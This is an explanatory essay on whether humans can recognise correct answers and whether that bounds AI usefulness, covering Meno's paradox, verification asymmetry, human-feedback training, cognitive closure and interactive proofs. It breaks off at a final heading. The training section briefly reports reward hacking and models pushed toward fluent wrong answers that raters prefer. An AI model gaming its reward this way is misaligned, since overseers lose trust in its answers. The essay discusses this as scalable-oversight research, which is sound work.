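# Is there a ceiling to human recognition of correct answers, and does it bound what AI can usefully tell us?

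## What would a ceiling on recognising correct answers be?

A recognition ceiling is a supposed limit beyond which people cannot tell correct answers from incorrect ones, even with help. Recognition here covers any means of telling them apart once someone has presented an answer, including working through it, testing it, or running a program on it. The question of whether such a ceiling exists matters more now that AI systems produce answers their users could not have found, but it is much older than AI. It appears in the *Meno*, a dialogue that Plato probably wrote about 385 BCE and set in 402 BCE, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Plato: Meno*. Socrates and his visitor Meno have failed to say what virtue is, and Socrates proposes that they keep looking. Meno objects by asking Socrates, if he did hit upon the answer, "how will you know it is the thing you did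 not know?" (Plato's *Meno*, translated by W. R. M. Lamb, 1924).

Meno also asks how anyone can search for something without knowing at all what it is, and what Socrates would propose as a candidate. Socrates restates Meno's questions as a dilemma that leaves out recognition. In the dilemma, nobody can inquire into what he knows, because he already knows it, or into what he does not know, because he does not know what to look for.

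Ebrey (2014), in *Meno's Paradox in Context*, reads Meno's challenge as a problem about recognising the answer. People who have lost their keys know what keys are, so they recognise them when they find them. Someone looking for a geometric proof knows the result to prove and how proofs work, so they can recognise a proof even if they find it by chance. But Socrates wants a definition that identifies the single thing because of which all the virtues are virtues. He also holds that nobody can know what virtue is like, or know any part of it such as justice, before knowing what virtue is. This leaves a seeker with no way to recognise the right definition, even after stating it by luck. Gail Fine and Terence Irwin read the challenge as a puzzle about someone whose mind is blank on the subject, but Ebrey points out that neither speaker is in that state; Meno, for example, has many beliefs about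 virtue.

Socrates replies with a demonstration. He asks a slave boy for the side of a square with twice the area of a given square. The boy first doubles the side, and sees from the drawing that this makes the square four times as big. His next guess is also too big. Finally he accepts the diagonal of the original square, which is right. A Fordham University course page, *Meno's Paradox*, concludes that the boy could not state the answer but could still recognise wrong answers and, eventually, the right one. That holds for the square, but geometry is one of Ebrey's easy cases, and a reader can still doubt that anybody would recognise the right definition of virtue on meeting it.

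### Finding, recognising, understanding, using

"Knowing the answer" can refer to four different abilities: finding an answer, recognising it as correct, understanding why it is correct, and using it. The difference between finding and recognising is clearest in arithmetic. In a high-school contest around 1960, Carl Pomerance, who later invented one of the main methods for factoring large numbers, had five minutes to factor 8051, or write it as a product of smaller whole numbers. Dividing by each prime number in turn, up to the square root of 8051 (just under 90), is sure to work, but 22 primes fail before 83 divides it exactly. Pomerance (1996) recalls in *A Tale of Two Sieves* that he wasted a couple of minutes looking for a clever way, started dividing too late, and missed the problem. The clever way was to write 8051 as 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7². A difference of two squares can always be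 written as a product, in this case (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), which is 83 × 97.

Confirming that 83 × 97 = 8051 takes one multiplication and no knowledge of either method. The same check rules out a plausible wrong answer such as 87 × 93, which equals 8091.

The gap in difficulty between finding factors and recognising them widens as the numbers grow. In the example from *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024), someone multiplies two 1000-digit primes and hands over only the product. A computer can check a proposed pair of factors in a split second, but finding the pair is practically impossible, and internet security depends on that difficulty.

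For many questions, checking an answer is no easier than finding it. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), gives the example of adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking the sum often takes as much work as doing it. Translation is similar, according to *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026), because really verifying a translated paragraph means translating it. The same is true of pulling one figure from an irregular table in each of a million PDF files, since checking any figure means opening the file, finding the table and reading the number. Some answers take far longer to check than to propose. Anyone can recommend a diet of bison and broccoli, as Wei says, but it would take years to learn whether it benefits the general population.

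There is no check like the multiplication for the question of which economic policy will serve a country best over the next thirty years. The results take thirty years to arrive and are mixed with the effects of everything else that happened, and the country never sees what the policies it rejected would have done. People who agree on every figure may still disagree about what "best" means. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, uses the term "fuzzy tasks" for work that lacks clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. The paper is about AI safety research, but the description fits the policy question well. A minister may hear a correct thirty-year forecast and be unable to tell it from an equally fluent wrong one.

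Understanding an answer takes more than recognising that it is correct. Someone who multiplies 83 by 97 has excellent reason to believe the product is 8051, but may have no idea why 8051 has those factors. Writing it as a difference of squares, 90² − 7², partly explains why. The gap between recognition and understanding can be very large. Torres (2026) reports in *No. 035* that in November 2026 mathematicians certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about 17 million lines of computer code, one day after its release, using checks that establish the result without explaining it. Mark Pesce generalises from cases like this in the essay *Limits of Truth*. He argues that a proof checker works the same way however capable the mind that produced the proof, so checking remains possible whatever the gap in ability between the maker of an answer and its recipient. The recipient does, however, lose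 the capacity to understand what they have checked and to judge whether it was worth wanting. Pesce's claim about checking is convincing for answers that come as proofs, but it doesn't help with the thirty-year policy, which comes with no proof to check.

People can use an answer that they could not devise, check or explain, as online shoppers do when they rely on encryption. They can also be unable to act on an answer that they have confirmed and fully understand, as when doctors are certain of a diagnosis and know how the disease works, but nobody can treat it.

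### Hard limits and practical limits

A limit on recognition is hard if no amount of time, tools or help would get anyone past it, and practical if checking is merely too slow or too expensive. Most of the limits people run into at work are practical. Seb Murray, writing for MIT's Sloan School of Management, describes companies whose AI tools write thousands of lines of code in minutes while staff review the output line by line and fall behind. Murray notes that the code often ships anyway. More reviewers would ease that problem, and so would better tools, sometimes dramatically. Wei observes that work done in advance can turn a slow check into a fast one. With an answer key, marking a competition problem is trivial, and with a thorough set of test cases, the marker can check a program without reading it.

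Practical limits are also hard to predict. Pomerance recalls a 129-digit number that, according to a 1976 estimate in *Scientific American*, would be safe from factoring for 40 quadrillion years. It was factored in 1994. The estimate was about finding an answer, not checking one, but the same caution seems warranted about claims that some check will never be feasible.

Clear examples of hard limits are scarcer. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can determine, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop, even though writing a program that stops is easy. The theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but it does not identify any particular correct answer that people could never confirm, and it applies to computers as much as to people.

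A recognition ceiling would have to stop the whole community, with its instruments and software, so one clever person's failure to check an answer is weak evidence that such a ceiling exists. Multiplying two 1000-digit numbers by hand takes about a million single-digit multiplications, which at one per second is more than eleven days without sleep. That is nearly impossible for one person with a pencil but trivial for anyone with a laptop. Similarly, no individual could test the bison diet, but a health service that followed thousands of patients might.

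### How language models learn from human judgement

People judge whether answers are correct when they build AI systems as well as when they use them. Most of these systems are language models, programs that produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. A language model runs on a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that during pre-training, developers expose the network to billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This makes the network good at continuing text, which is quite different from being good at answering questions, because the text people write contains wrong answers as well as right ones.

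Developers therefore adjust the model further. A standard method is training on human feedback, which strengthens the tendencies that human raters score highly. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes three stages. The model first trains on examples of good responses. Then it generates several responses to the same request, people rank or compare them, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response people will prefer. Finally, an algorithm adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher on the reward model, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting version.

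In the usual mathematical form, the reward model gives each answer a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give each answer an even chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 points gives the higher-scoring answer a chance of about 88%. The formula does not include correctness. Suppose that on some type of question 60% of raters prefer a fluent wrong answer to a right one. The scores that fit their choices put the wrong answer ahead by about 0.4, and the last stage of training then pushes the model towards it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that the score is a proxy learned from a finite set of comparisons. The score therefore also inherits any gaps in what the raters saw.

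The method relies on the same asymmetry as factoring, in that judging a response is typically faster and easier than writing an ideal one. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) concluded that people's capacity to evaluate output correctly sets a fundamental limit on the training. They expected that even seasoned experts would soon be unable to assess the best models' answers reliably. A model that the OpenAI team trained to criticise answers found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked "flawless". Those errors show only a practical limit of unaided raters, since people could see the mistakes when given the criticism.

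When a program can check answers, as it can for much of mathematics and code, developers can reward the model for passing the check without using human raters. Wei's proposed "verifier's law" states that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. If Wei is right, AI systems will be strongest on the questions where people least need to take an answer on trust, and are unlikely to be as strong on questions like the thirty-year policy. For tasks that no program can check, developers often use another language model as the judge. This is inexpensive to scale, but the judge's biases may carry over to the model being trained.

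Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, credits Paul Christiano with inventing training on human feedback. In November 2026, Christiano said that better graders would help for the next few generations of models, as would fixes for "reward hacks", which are ways of earning a high score without doing what the graders wanted. Beyond that, he thought no single current approach had more than a 50% chance of keeping a superintelligent system under control.

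### From a ceiling on recognition to a ceiling on usefulness

If people can neither check certain answers nor train a model to give them reliably, it is tempting to conclude that AI has nothing to offer on those questions. The reasoning has three steps:

1. An AI's answer is useful to people only if they can tell it from a wrong one.
2. Some correct answers are beyond what people can tell from wrong ones.
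3. So AI cannot usefully tell people those answers.

The conclusion follows if "can tell" means the same thing in both premises. If it means "can tell today with reasonable resources", premise 2 is plainly true, but the conclusion is only that some answers are of no use until checking them takes fewer resources. If it means "could ever tell, with all the help there is", the conclusion is much stronger and premise 2 needs a lot more support.

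Someone can deny premise 1 by pointing to uses that do not require judging whether each answer is right. For example, if the firm with a figure from each of a million PDF files checks 300 of them at random by hand and finds no errors, it can be about 95% confident that no more than one figure in a hundred is wrong. That may be enough for computing an average. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* describes consulting projects of this kind, where the job is to estimate whether a model's error rate is acceptable. A defender of premise 1 will answer that sampling is itself a means of recognition, and that it stops working once nobody can check any of the 300. A bolder objection to premise 1 is that an answer nobody can check may still be worth acting on as a gamble, if a wrong answer would do little harm and a right one would help a lot.

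To deny premise 2 is to hold that every correct answer can be given to people in some form they can check, perhaps with a certificate, which is extra information that makes the answer quick to check. Those who accept the premise can never give an example of a correct answer that people cannot recognise, because they would have to know it was correct, and then they would have recognised it. The case for premise 2 therefore has to be indirect. *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* uses chess. When a program recommends a move that a top grandmaster thinks is wrong, people no longer conclude that the program erred, so grandmasters' opinions cannot be used to score such moves. In chess, wins and losses can be used instead, but many subjects have nothing comparable.

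A post on the forum LessWrong, *Beyond our bandwidth*, imagines a quantum device, designed by a superintelligent AI, that passes every test people can afford but fails in rare conditions that only more expensive measurements would reveal. This limit is practical, though enormous, because it depends on what people can afford. To argue for a hard limit, a defender of premise 2 has to turn to the human mind itself and to cognitive closure, the idea that a mind's make-up may prevent it from ever grasping the answer to some question.

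## Are there truths no human mind could grasp?

The argument for cognitive closure usually starts from other animals. Rats can learn many mazes, but no amount of training teaches them one whose correct turns depend on prime numbers, because they lack the concept, as the linguist Noam Chomsky (2014) explains in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*. He argues that people are organisms too, so they should expect blind spots of their own. The genes that let an embryo grow arms and legs also keep it from growing wings, and Chomsky expects the inborn structure of the mind to similarly put some ideas within our reach and others beyond it.

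In *What Kind of Creatures Are We?*, Chomsky calls questions within human capacities "problems" and those beyond them "mysteries". Mysteries are relative to a species, so a differently built mind might find human mysteries easy, just as ants and bees navigate by instinct in ways that people can match only with instruments. Chomsky thinks the limits apply even to forming questions, so another mind might ask the right ones where no human could. He considers all of this a truism for anyone who accepts modern biology.

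The philosopher Jerry Fodor reached the same conclusion, which he called epistemic boundedness, without relying on evolution. Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, sets out Fodor's argument roughly as follows:

1. Human minds have built-in structure.
2. A mind with built-in structure can form only some of the possible beliefs about the world.
3. A mind that can form only some of the possible beliefs is closed to some significant truths.
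4. So human minds are closed to some significant truths.

Vlerick accepts the first two steps and rejects the third. He imagines one creature that locates points in space by two coordinates, and another that divides space into frames, each frame into smaller ones, and so on. The second creature may be unable to think in coordinates, but it can pick out any point as precisely as the first. A mind can therefore lack many ways of representing the world and still be able to represent every part of it.

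This shows that closure doesn't follow from built-in structure, which is all Vlerick claims. Closure is still possible, because some ways of representing things leave things out. A creature whose only number words were "one", "two" and "many" could not express the difference between 8051 and 8091. The general argument cannot settle whether human thought is more like the frames or the three number words, because that depends on the particulars of human thought.

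### McGinn's argument about consciousness

Fodor and Chomsky argue that there are probably mysteries without proving of any question that it is one. Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989), picks a question and tries to show that people can never answer it. He defines a type of mind as cognitively closed to a property, or to a theory, if its ways of forming concepts can never produce a grasp of it. His question is how activity in the brain gives rise to conscious experience, and his argument eliminates the possible routes to an answer one at a time:

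1. Some natural property of the brain explains why brains produce consciousness. McGinn calls it P. The alternative is to accept a miracle, and nobody accepts one for the origin of life, which also came from ordinary matter.
2. Introspection cannot reveal P. It acquaints people with their experiences, such as pain or seeing yellow, but not with how those experiences depend on the brain.
3. Perception cannot reveal P. Someone who looks into a living brain sees shapes, colours and textures, but never the owner's experiences. The senses present things laid out in space, and McGinn thinks no spatial property could make it intelligible that a brain is conscious.
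4. Inference from what people perceive cannot reach P either. Scientists introduce unobservable things to explain observations, often by extending what they already know, as when they think of molecules as very small objects. Observations of the brain as a physical object need only physical explanations. They never give anyone a reason to bring in consciousness, or the property that explains it.
5. So people can never form the concept of P.

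McGinn adds an argument from bats, which find their way by echoes. A general theory of consciousness would explain how a bat's brain produces a bat's experiences. To understand the theory, people would need a concept of those experiences, and McGinn thinks they can't form one because they don't have such experiences themselves.

McGinn thinks greater intelligence would not help. He compares people to an imaginary creature whose every idea is a copy of some sensation. It could notice that heating a gas in a closed container raises the pressure and wonder why, but it could never think of atoms. The true theory of consciousness might even be simple. Consciousness appeared early in evolution, and McGinn suspects it is easier to build than language, which people understand better.

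This argument by elimination works only if its list of routes is complete, and the list looks incomplete. Neuroscientists record what a person's brain is doing while the person reports what they feel, so their data include consciousness from the start, and step 4 doesn't obviously apply to inferences from both kinds of data together. McGinn answers that concepts drawn from either brains or experiences cannot bridge the gap between the two. But a new concept might come from neither. He admits that mathematical concepts seem to depend on neither perception nor introspection, and he suggests that a mind that thought about brains and experiences as people think about numbers might solve the problem. He says such a mind would have to be very different from ours, but people already have mathematical ability, and he gives no detailed reason why they could not extend it this far.

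### Representing an answer and finding it intuitive

Another objection is that McGinn mistakes bewilderment for ignorance. In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry (2017) distinguish representational closure, in which people can never produce the true theory of something, from psychological closure, in which they can never intuitively grasp that theory, whether or not they have it.

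Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) point out in *The end of science?* that mathematicians can exactly describe a tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube, although they may be unable to picture it. Each added dimension doubles the number of corners, so a square has 4, a cube 8 and a tesseract 16. Four edges meet at every corner of a tesseract and each edge joins two corners, so it has 16 × 4 ÷ 2 = 32 edges. A reader can follow this calculation without picturing the tesseract. Physicists are in a similar position with quantum mechanics, which predicts experimental results extremely accurately but describes particles in ways that defy common sense.

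Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn's evidence supports only psychological closure. They quote his later book *Problems in Philosophy*, where he describes how the head "spins in theoretical disarray" at the thought of matter producing mind. Their criticism is less fair to his 1989 paper, which calls past failure suggestive but not conclusive and then makes an argument about how people form concepts. But it does apply to step 3, which McGinn supports mainly by inviting readers to imagine something visible in the brain that would remove the mystery and predicting that they will fail. Their failure would show only that nothing they imagined felt satisfying, and a correct theory might not feel satisfying.

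McGinn's best answer is that an explanation should remove the mystery, so a formula that predicts experiences from brain states would not be an explanation. In *Mysterianism Revisited*, he writes that understanding a theory differs from understanding what the theory is about. Chomsky finds the same gap in the history of physics. In Isaac Newton's theory, the sun pulls on the Earth across empty space, and Newton himself called such action at a distance "so great an Absurdity" that no competent thinker could believe it. Physicists came to accept the theory anyway. In Chomsky's account, they never explained how bodies could attract each other, and instead lowered their aim from making the world intelligible to having intelligible theories about it.

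Boudry and colleagues are more hopeful about intuition itself. The ideas that the Earth moves and that invisible organisms can kill people once seemed as bizarre as quantum mechanics does now. Physics students begin by trusting the mathematics, but experts often sense that a result is wrong before they can say why. McGinn replies that a mystery can remain after people get used to it. That seems right about gravity. Few people today are troubled by action at a distance, but it isn't obvious that they understand it better than Newton did. McGinn's reply is less convincing about the experts, who are not only comfortable with the physics but can often tell what a calculation will show before they do it.

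### Tools, notation and other people

Another weakness of the animal comparisons is that they compare unaided minds. Vlerick notes that people cannot fly by flapping their arms but can fly in aeroplanes. Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists who visited the Earth 40,000 years ago and reported that its inhabitants would never understand curved space-time, because nothing in their evolution had prepared them for it. Human brains have changed little since then, but satellite navigation now relies on the theory of curved space-time. People came to understand it through writing, mathematics, instruments and collaboration. Probably no single physicist understands everything that went into discovering the Higgs boson, a particle that took a huge experiment to detect, but the scientific community does.

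These aids also work in combination. A new notation can make a new instrument possible, and the instrument's results may call for another notation. Boudry and colleagues therefore argue that anyone who calls a question a permanent mystery has to show that no combination of aids, including those nobody has invented yet, would bring people closer to the answer. The more exactly McGinn describes why the human mind is mismatched with consciousness, the more he seems to know about consciousness, which he claims humans cannot understand.

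McGinn could reply that tools add power but not new kinds of concept, so a faster computer would help no more here than larger frontal lobes. Vlerick anticipates this reply and argues that tools can change our concepts too. Immanuel Kant held that human minds must think of space and time as separate and absolute, yet Einstein, with the help of mathematics, replaced that way of thinking with another.

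However, it is just as hard to show that some combination of aids will answer every question as to show that none will answer a particular one. Past success is also a biased sample, because the history of science is mostly a record of questions that were answered. If some questions were permanent mysteries, that record would look much the same, with a few old problems still unsolved, as consciousness is now.

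Boudry and colleagues suggest that inquiry is more likely to slow down gradually than to stop abruptly. Each advance takes more effort than the last, but there is no point at which the next one becomes impossible, so every limit would be a practical one. But progress that never stops can still have a ceiling. If each decade brought half as much progress as the decade before, progress would never stop, yet the total would never exceed twice what the first decade brought. To rule out a ceiling, the optimists would need to show that the steps do not shrink too fast, and their examples cannot show that.

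### Are people universal explainers?

The physicist David Deutsch makes a more ambitious argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). A simple adding machine can only add, but a universal computer can run any program that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. A person with a pencil and enough paper can also follow the steps of any program. If all thinking is a kind of computation, then an alien or artificial mind could be faster than people or have more memory, but it could not do anything different in kind, and people can get more speed and memory by building machines. Deutsch concludes that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that anyone can. Boudry and colleagues similarly suggest that other animals may be limited like an adding machine, while human thought can be extended indefinitely.

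If Deutsch is right, the rat is a poor model for human limits, because a person can follow any program and a rat cannot. Chomsky replies that something infinite can still have limits. English has infinitely many sentences, but none of them is Greek, and there are infinitely many whole numbers, but they don't include the numbers between them. This is a good answer to the claim that endless progress will reach everything, but a weaker one to the argument from universality, which depends on people being able to follow every possible program, not just on progress never ending.

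The weak point in Deutsch's argument is the step from following a program to grasping what it does. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by looking up rules for manipulating the characters, without understanding a word. Similarly, a clerk who carried out every step of a superintelligent program by hand would produce its conclusions but might have no idea what they meant. Deutsch can say that explaining something is a creative activity, quite unlike obeying rules. That may be true, but then the claim that people can explain everything is a further one, which the theorem about universal computers doesn't support.

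Time is a separate difficulty. A person reading the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof at one line a minute, for 2,000 hours a year, would need about 142 years. A hundred readers could split the work and finish in about 17 months, but each would have read only a hundredth of the proof. Deutsch's defenders can fairly reply that nobody understands a proof by reading code line by line, and that a good explanation may be far shorter.

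Not every truth is guaranteed to have a short explanation. Nearly all strings of a million zeros and ones, for example, can't be described much more briefly than by listing their digits. There are too few short descriptions for them all, and fewer than one string in a thousand has a description more than ten digits shorter than itself. These strings are mostly noise that nobody wants explained, and it is unknown whether any truth people care about is equally hard to summarize. Universality doesn't settle the question, because a universal computer may need more time than a human lifetime.

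### Fitch's paradox

A short piece of logic seems to prove outright that some truths are unknowable. The logician Frederic Fitch published it in 1963. Suppose that an oak tree had an odd number of leaves at noon on 1 June 1650, that nobody counted them, and that nobody will ever find out. Let p stand for "the number of leaves was odd". The argument then runs:

1. p is true, and nobody ever knows p.
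2. So the combined statement "p, and nobody ever knows p" is true. Call it q.
3. Suppose that somebody, at some time, knew q.
4. Anyone who knows a combined statement knows both of its parts, so this person would know p.
5. People can only know what is true, so the other part of q would be true as well, and nobody would ever know p.
6. Steps 4 and 5 contradict each other, so nobody can ever know q.

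If the number of leaves was even, the same argument works with "even" in place of "odd". One of the two combined statements is therefore a truth that nobody can know, although nobody can say which. Philosophers call this a paradox because it seems to turn the modest view that every truth can be known into the absurd view that every truth, including whether the number of leaves was odd or even, is known by somebody at some time.

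The result creates a kind of recognition ceiling. Someone who hears q cannot confirm it, because confirming the first half would make the second half false. But anybody standing under the tree in 1650 could have counted the leaves, and p would then have been ordinary knowledge. The statement q is unknowable only because it includes the claim that p is never known. The argument applies to any community of knowers, human or artificial, that misses even one truth, because it does not depend on how human minds work.

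The philosopher Neil Tennant responds by limiting the claim that every truth is knowable to truths that someone could know without contradiction. This excludes q but keeps almost everything people want to know, including the explanation of consciousness. The paradox gives no reason to think people could not know these truths.

### Limits that bind every reasoner

Vlerick and Boudry count a limit as cognitive closure only if it comes from the mind in question. Nobody on Earth can observe what lies beyond the edge of the visible universe, and an alien here with far better senses couldn't either. If some natural processes are truly random, even a perfect mind could not predict their outcomes with certainty.

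Chaotic systems impose the same kind of limit in everyday life. A system is chaotic if small uncertainties about its present state grow exponentially. If errors in a weather forecast doubled every day, extending the forecast by ten days would require initial measurements about a thousand times more precise (2^10 = 1,024), and extending it by twenty days would require about a million times the precision. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that even a superintelligence would face a low ceiling on such predictions, because quantum physics sets a minimum uncertainty that no amount of intelligence can remove. It might still do better than people at forecasting averages or finding patterns that people have missed.

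Another such limit is Turing's theorem that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could do this. Somebody could then write a program D that runs H on D itself and does the opposite of what H predicts. If H predicts that D will stop, D runs for ever, and if H predicts that D will run for ever, D stops. H is wrong about D in both cases, so H cannot exist.

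If a program stops, anyone can in principle confirm it by running the program for long enough. If it never stops, people need a proof, and no fixed set of reliable proof rules can supply one for every such program. If one could, a computer could run any program while searching for a proof that it never stops. One or the other would eventually succeed, so the computer could always determine whether a program stops, which Turing showed to be impossible. People can adopt stronger rules, but they need some reason to trust them, and so would a machine.

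A ceiling on human recognition would matter only for answers that some other mind could have but people could not. A limit that binds machines as well as people does not create such answers. If an AI system cannot forecast the weather on a particular day next year, it has no reliable forecast for people to fail to recognise. It might make a lucky guess, but anybody could check that guess by waiting.

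### What closure would mean for recognition

If people were representationally closed to an answer, being shown it would not help. McGinn imagines God offering people P "on a plate". He thinks the sense of mystery would disappear, so in his view people lack only the concept of P. But he calls the offer impossible, because people have no way to take the concept in. If McGinn is right and an AI system wrote out the true theory of consciousness, no human could understand its central terms or tell the theory from a false one written in equally incomprehensible terms.

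People might still be able to recognise some consequences of a truth they cannot grasp. A rat in a prime-number maze has no idea what a prime is, but it can tell which routes work by whether it finds food at the end. Vlerick describes a colour-blind man who learns which objects are red by asking his wife, and chemists who identify acids by watching litmus paper change colour. People might similarly use a theory of consciousness they cannot understand to predict which patients under anaesthetic will later report having been awake, and compare the predictions with the reports. Good results would be evidence that the theory predicts well, but they would not show that it explains consciousness correctly, because a rival theory that made the same predictions would pass the same tests. That would be a serious loss for McGinn, who wants the explanation, but a hospital might be satisfied with accurate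 predictions.

Psychological closure is much less of an obstacle. Vlerick and Boudry describe a scientist who has no intuitive sense of a theory but still judges it correct because it came out of careful research and survived testing. Physicists judged Newton's theory in much the same way, so Chomsky's best historical example of a mystery is also an example of successful recognition. It is a separate question whether an answer that nobody understands can count as knowledge. Recognising such an answer requires only a check that people can carry out and that wrong answers would probably fail. Computer scientists have worked out in detail how much a weak checker can confirm this way.

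## How can a checker confirm an answer it could never have found?

A checker can confirm an answer it could never have found if the answer comes with the right certificate. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes a logical formula true. Take the formula

(a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c)

Someone who claims that the formula is satisfiable can offer "a true, b false, c true" as a certificate. The checker then confirms that each bracket contains something true. A formula with 100 variables has about 10^30 possible choices of true and false values. A computer trying a billion every second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all, but checking a single choice would still be almost instant.

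Questions like this make up the class NP. A type of yes-or-no question belongs to NP if it has a fast checking procedure that accepts some short certificate when the answer is yes and accepts nothing when the answer is no. "Fast" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, lists factoring, jigsaws and Sudoku as examples. Whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most n symbols in a given formal system is also an NP question, because a checker can go through a proposed proof line by line.

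The definition doesn't guarantee a short proof when the answer is no. Suppose someone adds two more brackets to the formula, (not a or b) and (a or not b). No choice satisfies it now, and in this case the explanation is short. The new brackets force a and b to be equal, the first bracket then makes both of them true, and the other two need c to be both true and false. But nobody knows a way to keep such explanations short for every unsatisfiable formula, and most computer scientists doubt that there is one. *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992) gives the example of colouring a network with three colours so that linked points always differ. A colouring proves that it can be done, but nobody knows of a similar certificate for networks where it can't.

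### Is finding really harder than checking?

Checking is easy for NP questions by definition, but the claim that finding is harder is only a conjecture. P is the class of questions that a computer can answer fast without a certificate. If P = NP, anyone who could check answers quickly could also find them quickly. Kurt Gödel raised a version of this problem in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann. He pointed out that a fast enough method of finding proofs would let machines take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions. Trying every candidate is far too slow, since a search for a 1000-symbol proof may have to go through 2^1000 of them.

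P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when the computer scientist Lance Fortnow discussed it in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity. Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP and does not expect to live to see a proof, whether from people or machines. One reader objected that AI may soon do hundreds of years' worth of mathematics in months, and asked how anyone could be so sure about the next few centuries of research. Fortnow's own record supports this objection, since he admits in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that in 2022 he did not imagine AI finding proofs by itself within five years. In October 2026 AI also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the difficulty of satisfiability that is stronger than P ≠ NP, although Fortnow expects the new algorithm never to beat existing methods in practice.

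Recognition depends only partly on whether P = NP. If P = NP, more answers would be easy to find, and no certificate would become harder to check. "No" answers would also become quick to confirm, because the checker could work them out.

### Questions the prover cannot predict

A checker who can ask questions can confirm more than one who only reads certificates. Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and his wife says they are different colours. To test her claim, he can hold them behind his back, toss a coin to decide whether to swap them, then show them again and ask her whether he did. She will always be right if the colours differ, but can only guess if they don't, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. After 20 right answers, he has excellent reason to believe the colours differ, even though he can't see it.

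Aaronson describes a mathematical version devised by Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson. The wizard Merlin wants to convince King Arthur that two networks of 10,000 points have different structures, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. There are far too many relabellings for Arthur to check, so he secretly picks one of the networks at random, shuffles its labels and asks Merlin which one it was. If the two networks had the same structure, the shuffled copy would be equally likely to have come from either, and even an all-powerful Merlin could only guess.

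Computer scientists call an exchange like this an interactive proof. The prover may have unlimited computing power and may lie. The verifier has to work fast but can toss coins. It has a small chance of error, which repeating the exchange can reduce as far as anyone likes.

### The sum-check protocol

Sum-check is an interactive proof for the total of a formula over a huge number of cases. As a small example, let g(x, y) = x + 2y + 3xy, and suppose the prover claims that the four values of g with x and y each equal to 0 or 1 add up to 9. (The values are 0, 1, 2 and 6, so this is true.) All the arithmetic is modulo 97, so only the remainder after dividing by 97 counts, and 170 becomes 73.

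1. The prover adds the cases y = 0 and y = 1 together, leaving x open, and sends the result, 5x + 2.
2. The verifier puts in x = 0 and x = 1, gets 2 and 7, and confirms that they add up to 9. Then she picks a random number from 0 to 96, say x = 10, for which 5x + 2 is 52. The prover now has to show that g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) = 52.
3. The prover sends g with x fixed at 10 and y still open, which is 10 + 32y.
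4. The verifier puts in y = 0 and y = 1, gets 10 and 42, and confirms that they add up to 52. Then she picks another random number, say y = 5, for which 10 + 32y is 170, or 73.
5. The verifier works out g(10, 5) from the original formula. It is 10 + 10 + 150 = 170, which is also 73, so she accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims that the total is 12. The honest message 5x + 2 would fail the first check, so the prover must send a line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 12, such as 8x + 2. Two different straight lines meet at most once, even modulo 97, and these two meet only at x = 0. Unless the verifier picks 0, the prover must defend another false claim. At x = 10, for example, the false line gives 82, but the true value is 52. The prover might then send 10 + 62y, which passes the next check because 10 + 72 = 82. But this line agrees with the true one, 10 + 32y, only at y = 0. If the verifier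 picks y = 5, the prover's line gives 29 while g(10, 5) is 73, and she rejects the claim.

The prover has two chances to be lucky, each with a probability of at most 1/97, so a false total passes the check with probability at most 2/97, or about 2%. MIT's *SumCheck* (2026) shows by the same reasoning that the general bound is m × d / p, where the formula has m variables, none raised to a power higher than d, and the arithmetic is modulo a prime p. A bigger prime reduces the risk with little extra computation. If the prime is 128 binary digits long, the chance of error is negligible.

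With two variables, the protocol saves the verifier no work, because adding four numbers is easier than running it. But each extra variable doubles the number of cases and adds only one round. With 40 variables there are about 1.1 trillion cases, while the verifier reads 40 short messages and evaluates g once. She would need a prime much larger than 97, because with 97 the upper bound on her chance of accepting a wrong answer is 40/97, or about 41%.

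Sum-check can also confirm the "no" answers that lack short certificates. *Lecture Notes 22*, from Boston University, explains how to turn a logical formula into arithmetic. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "not a" becomes 1 − a, "a and b" becomes ab, and "a or b" becomes 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). The satisfiable formula above becomes

[1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)] × [1 − a(1 − c)] × [1 − bc]

This equals 1 for every choice that satisfies the formula and 0 for every other choice, so its sum over all eight choices is 2, the number of choices that satisfy the formula. With the two extra brackets, the sum is 0. A prover can therefore use sum-check to convince a verifier that a formula is unsatisfiable without showing separately that each choice fails. The prime has to be larger than the number of choices, because otherwise a positive count might leave a remainder of 0 when divided by the prime.

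### What a weak judge could check in principle

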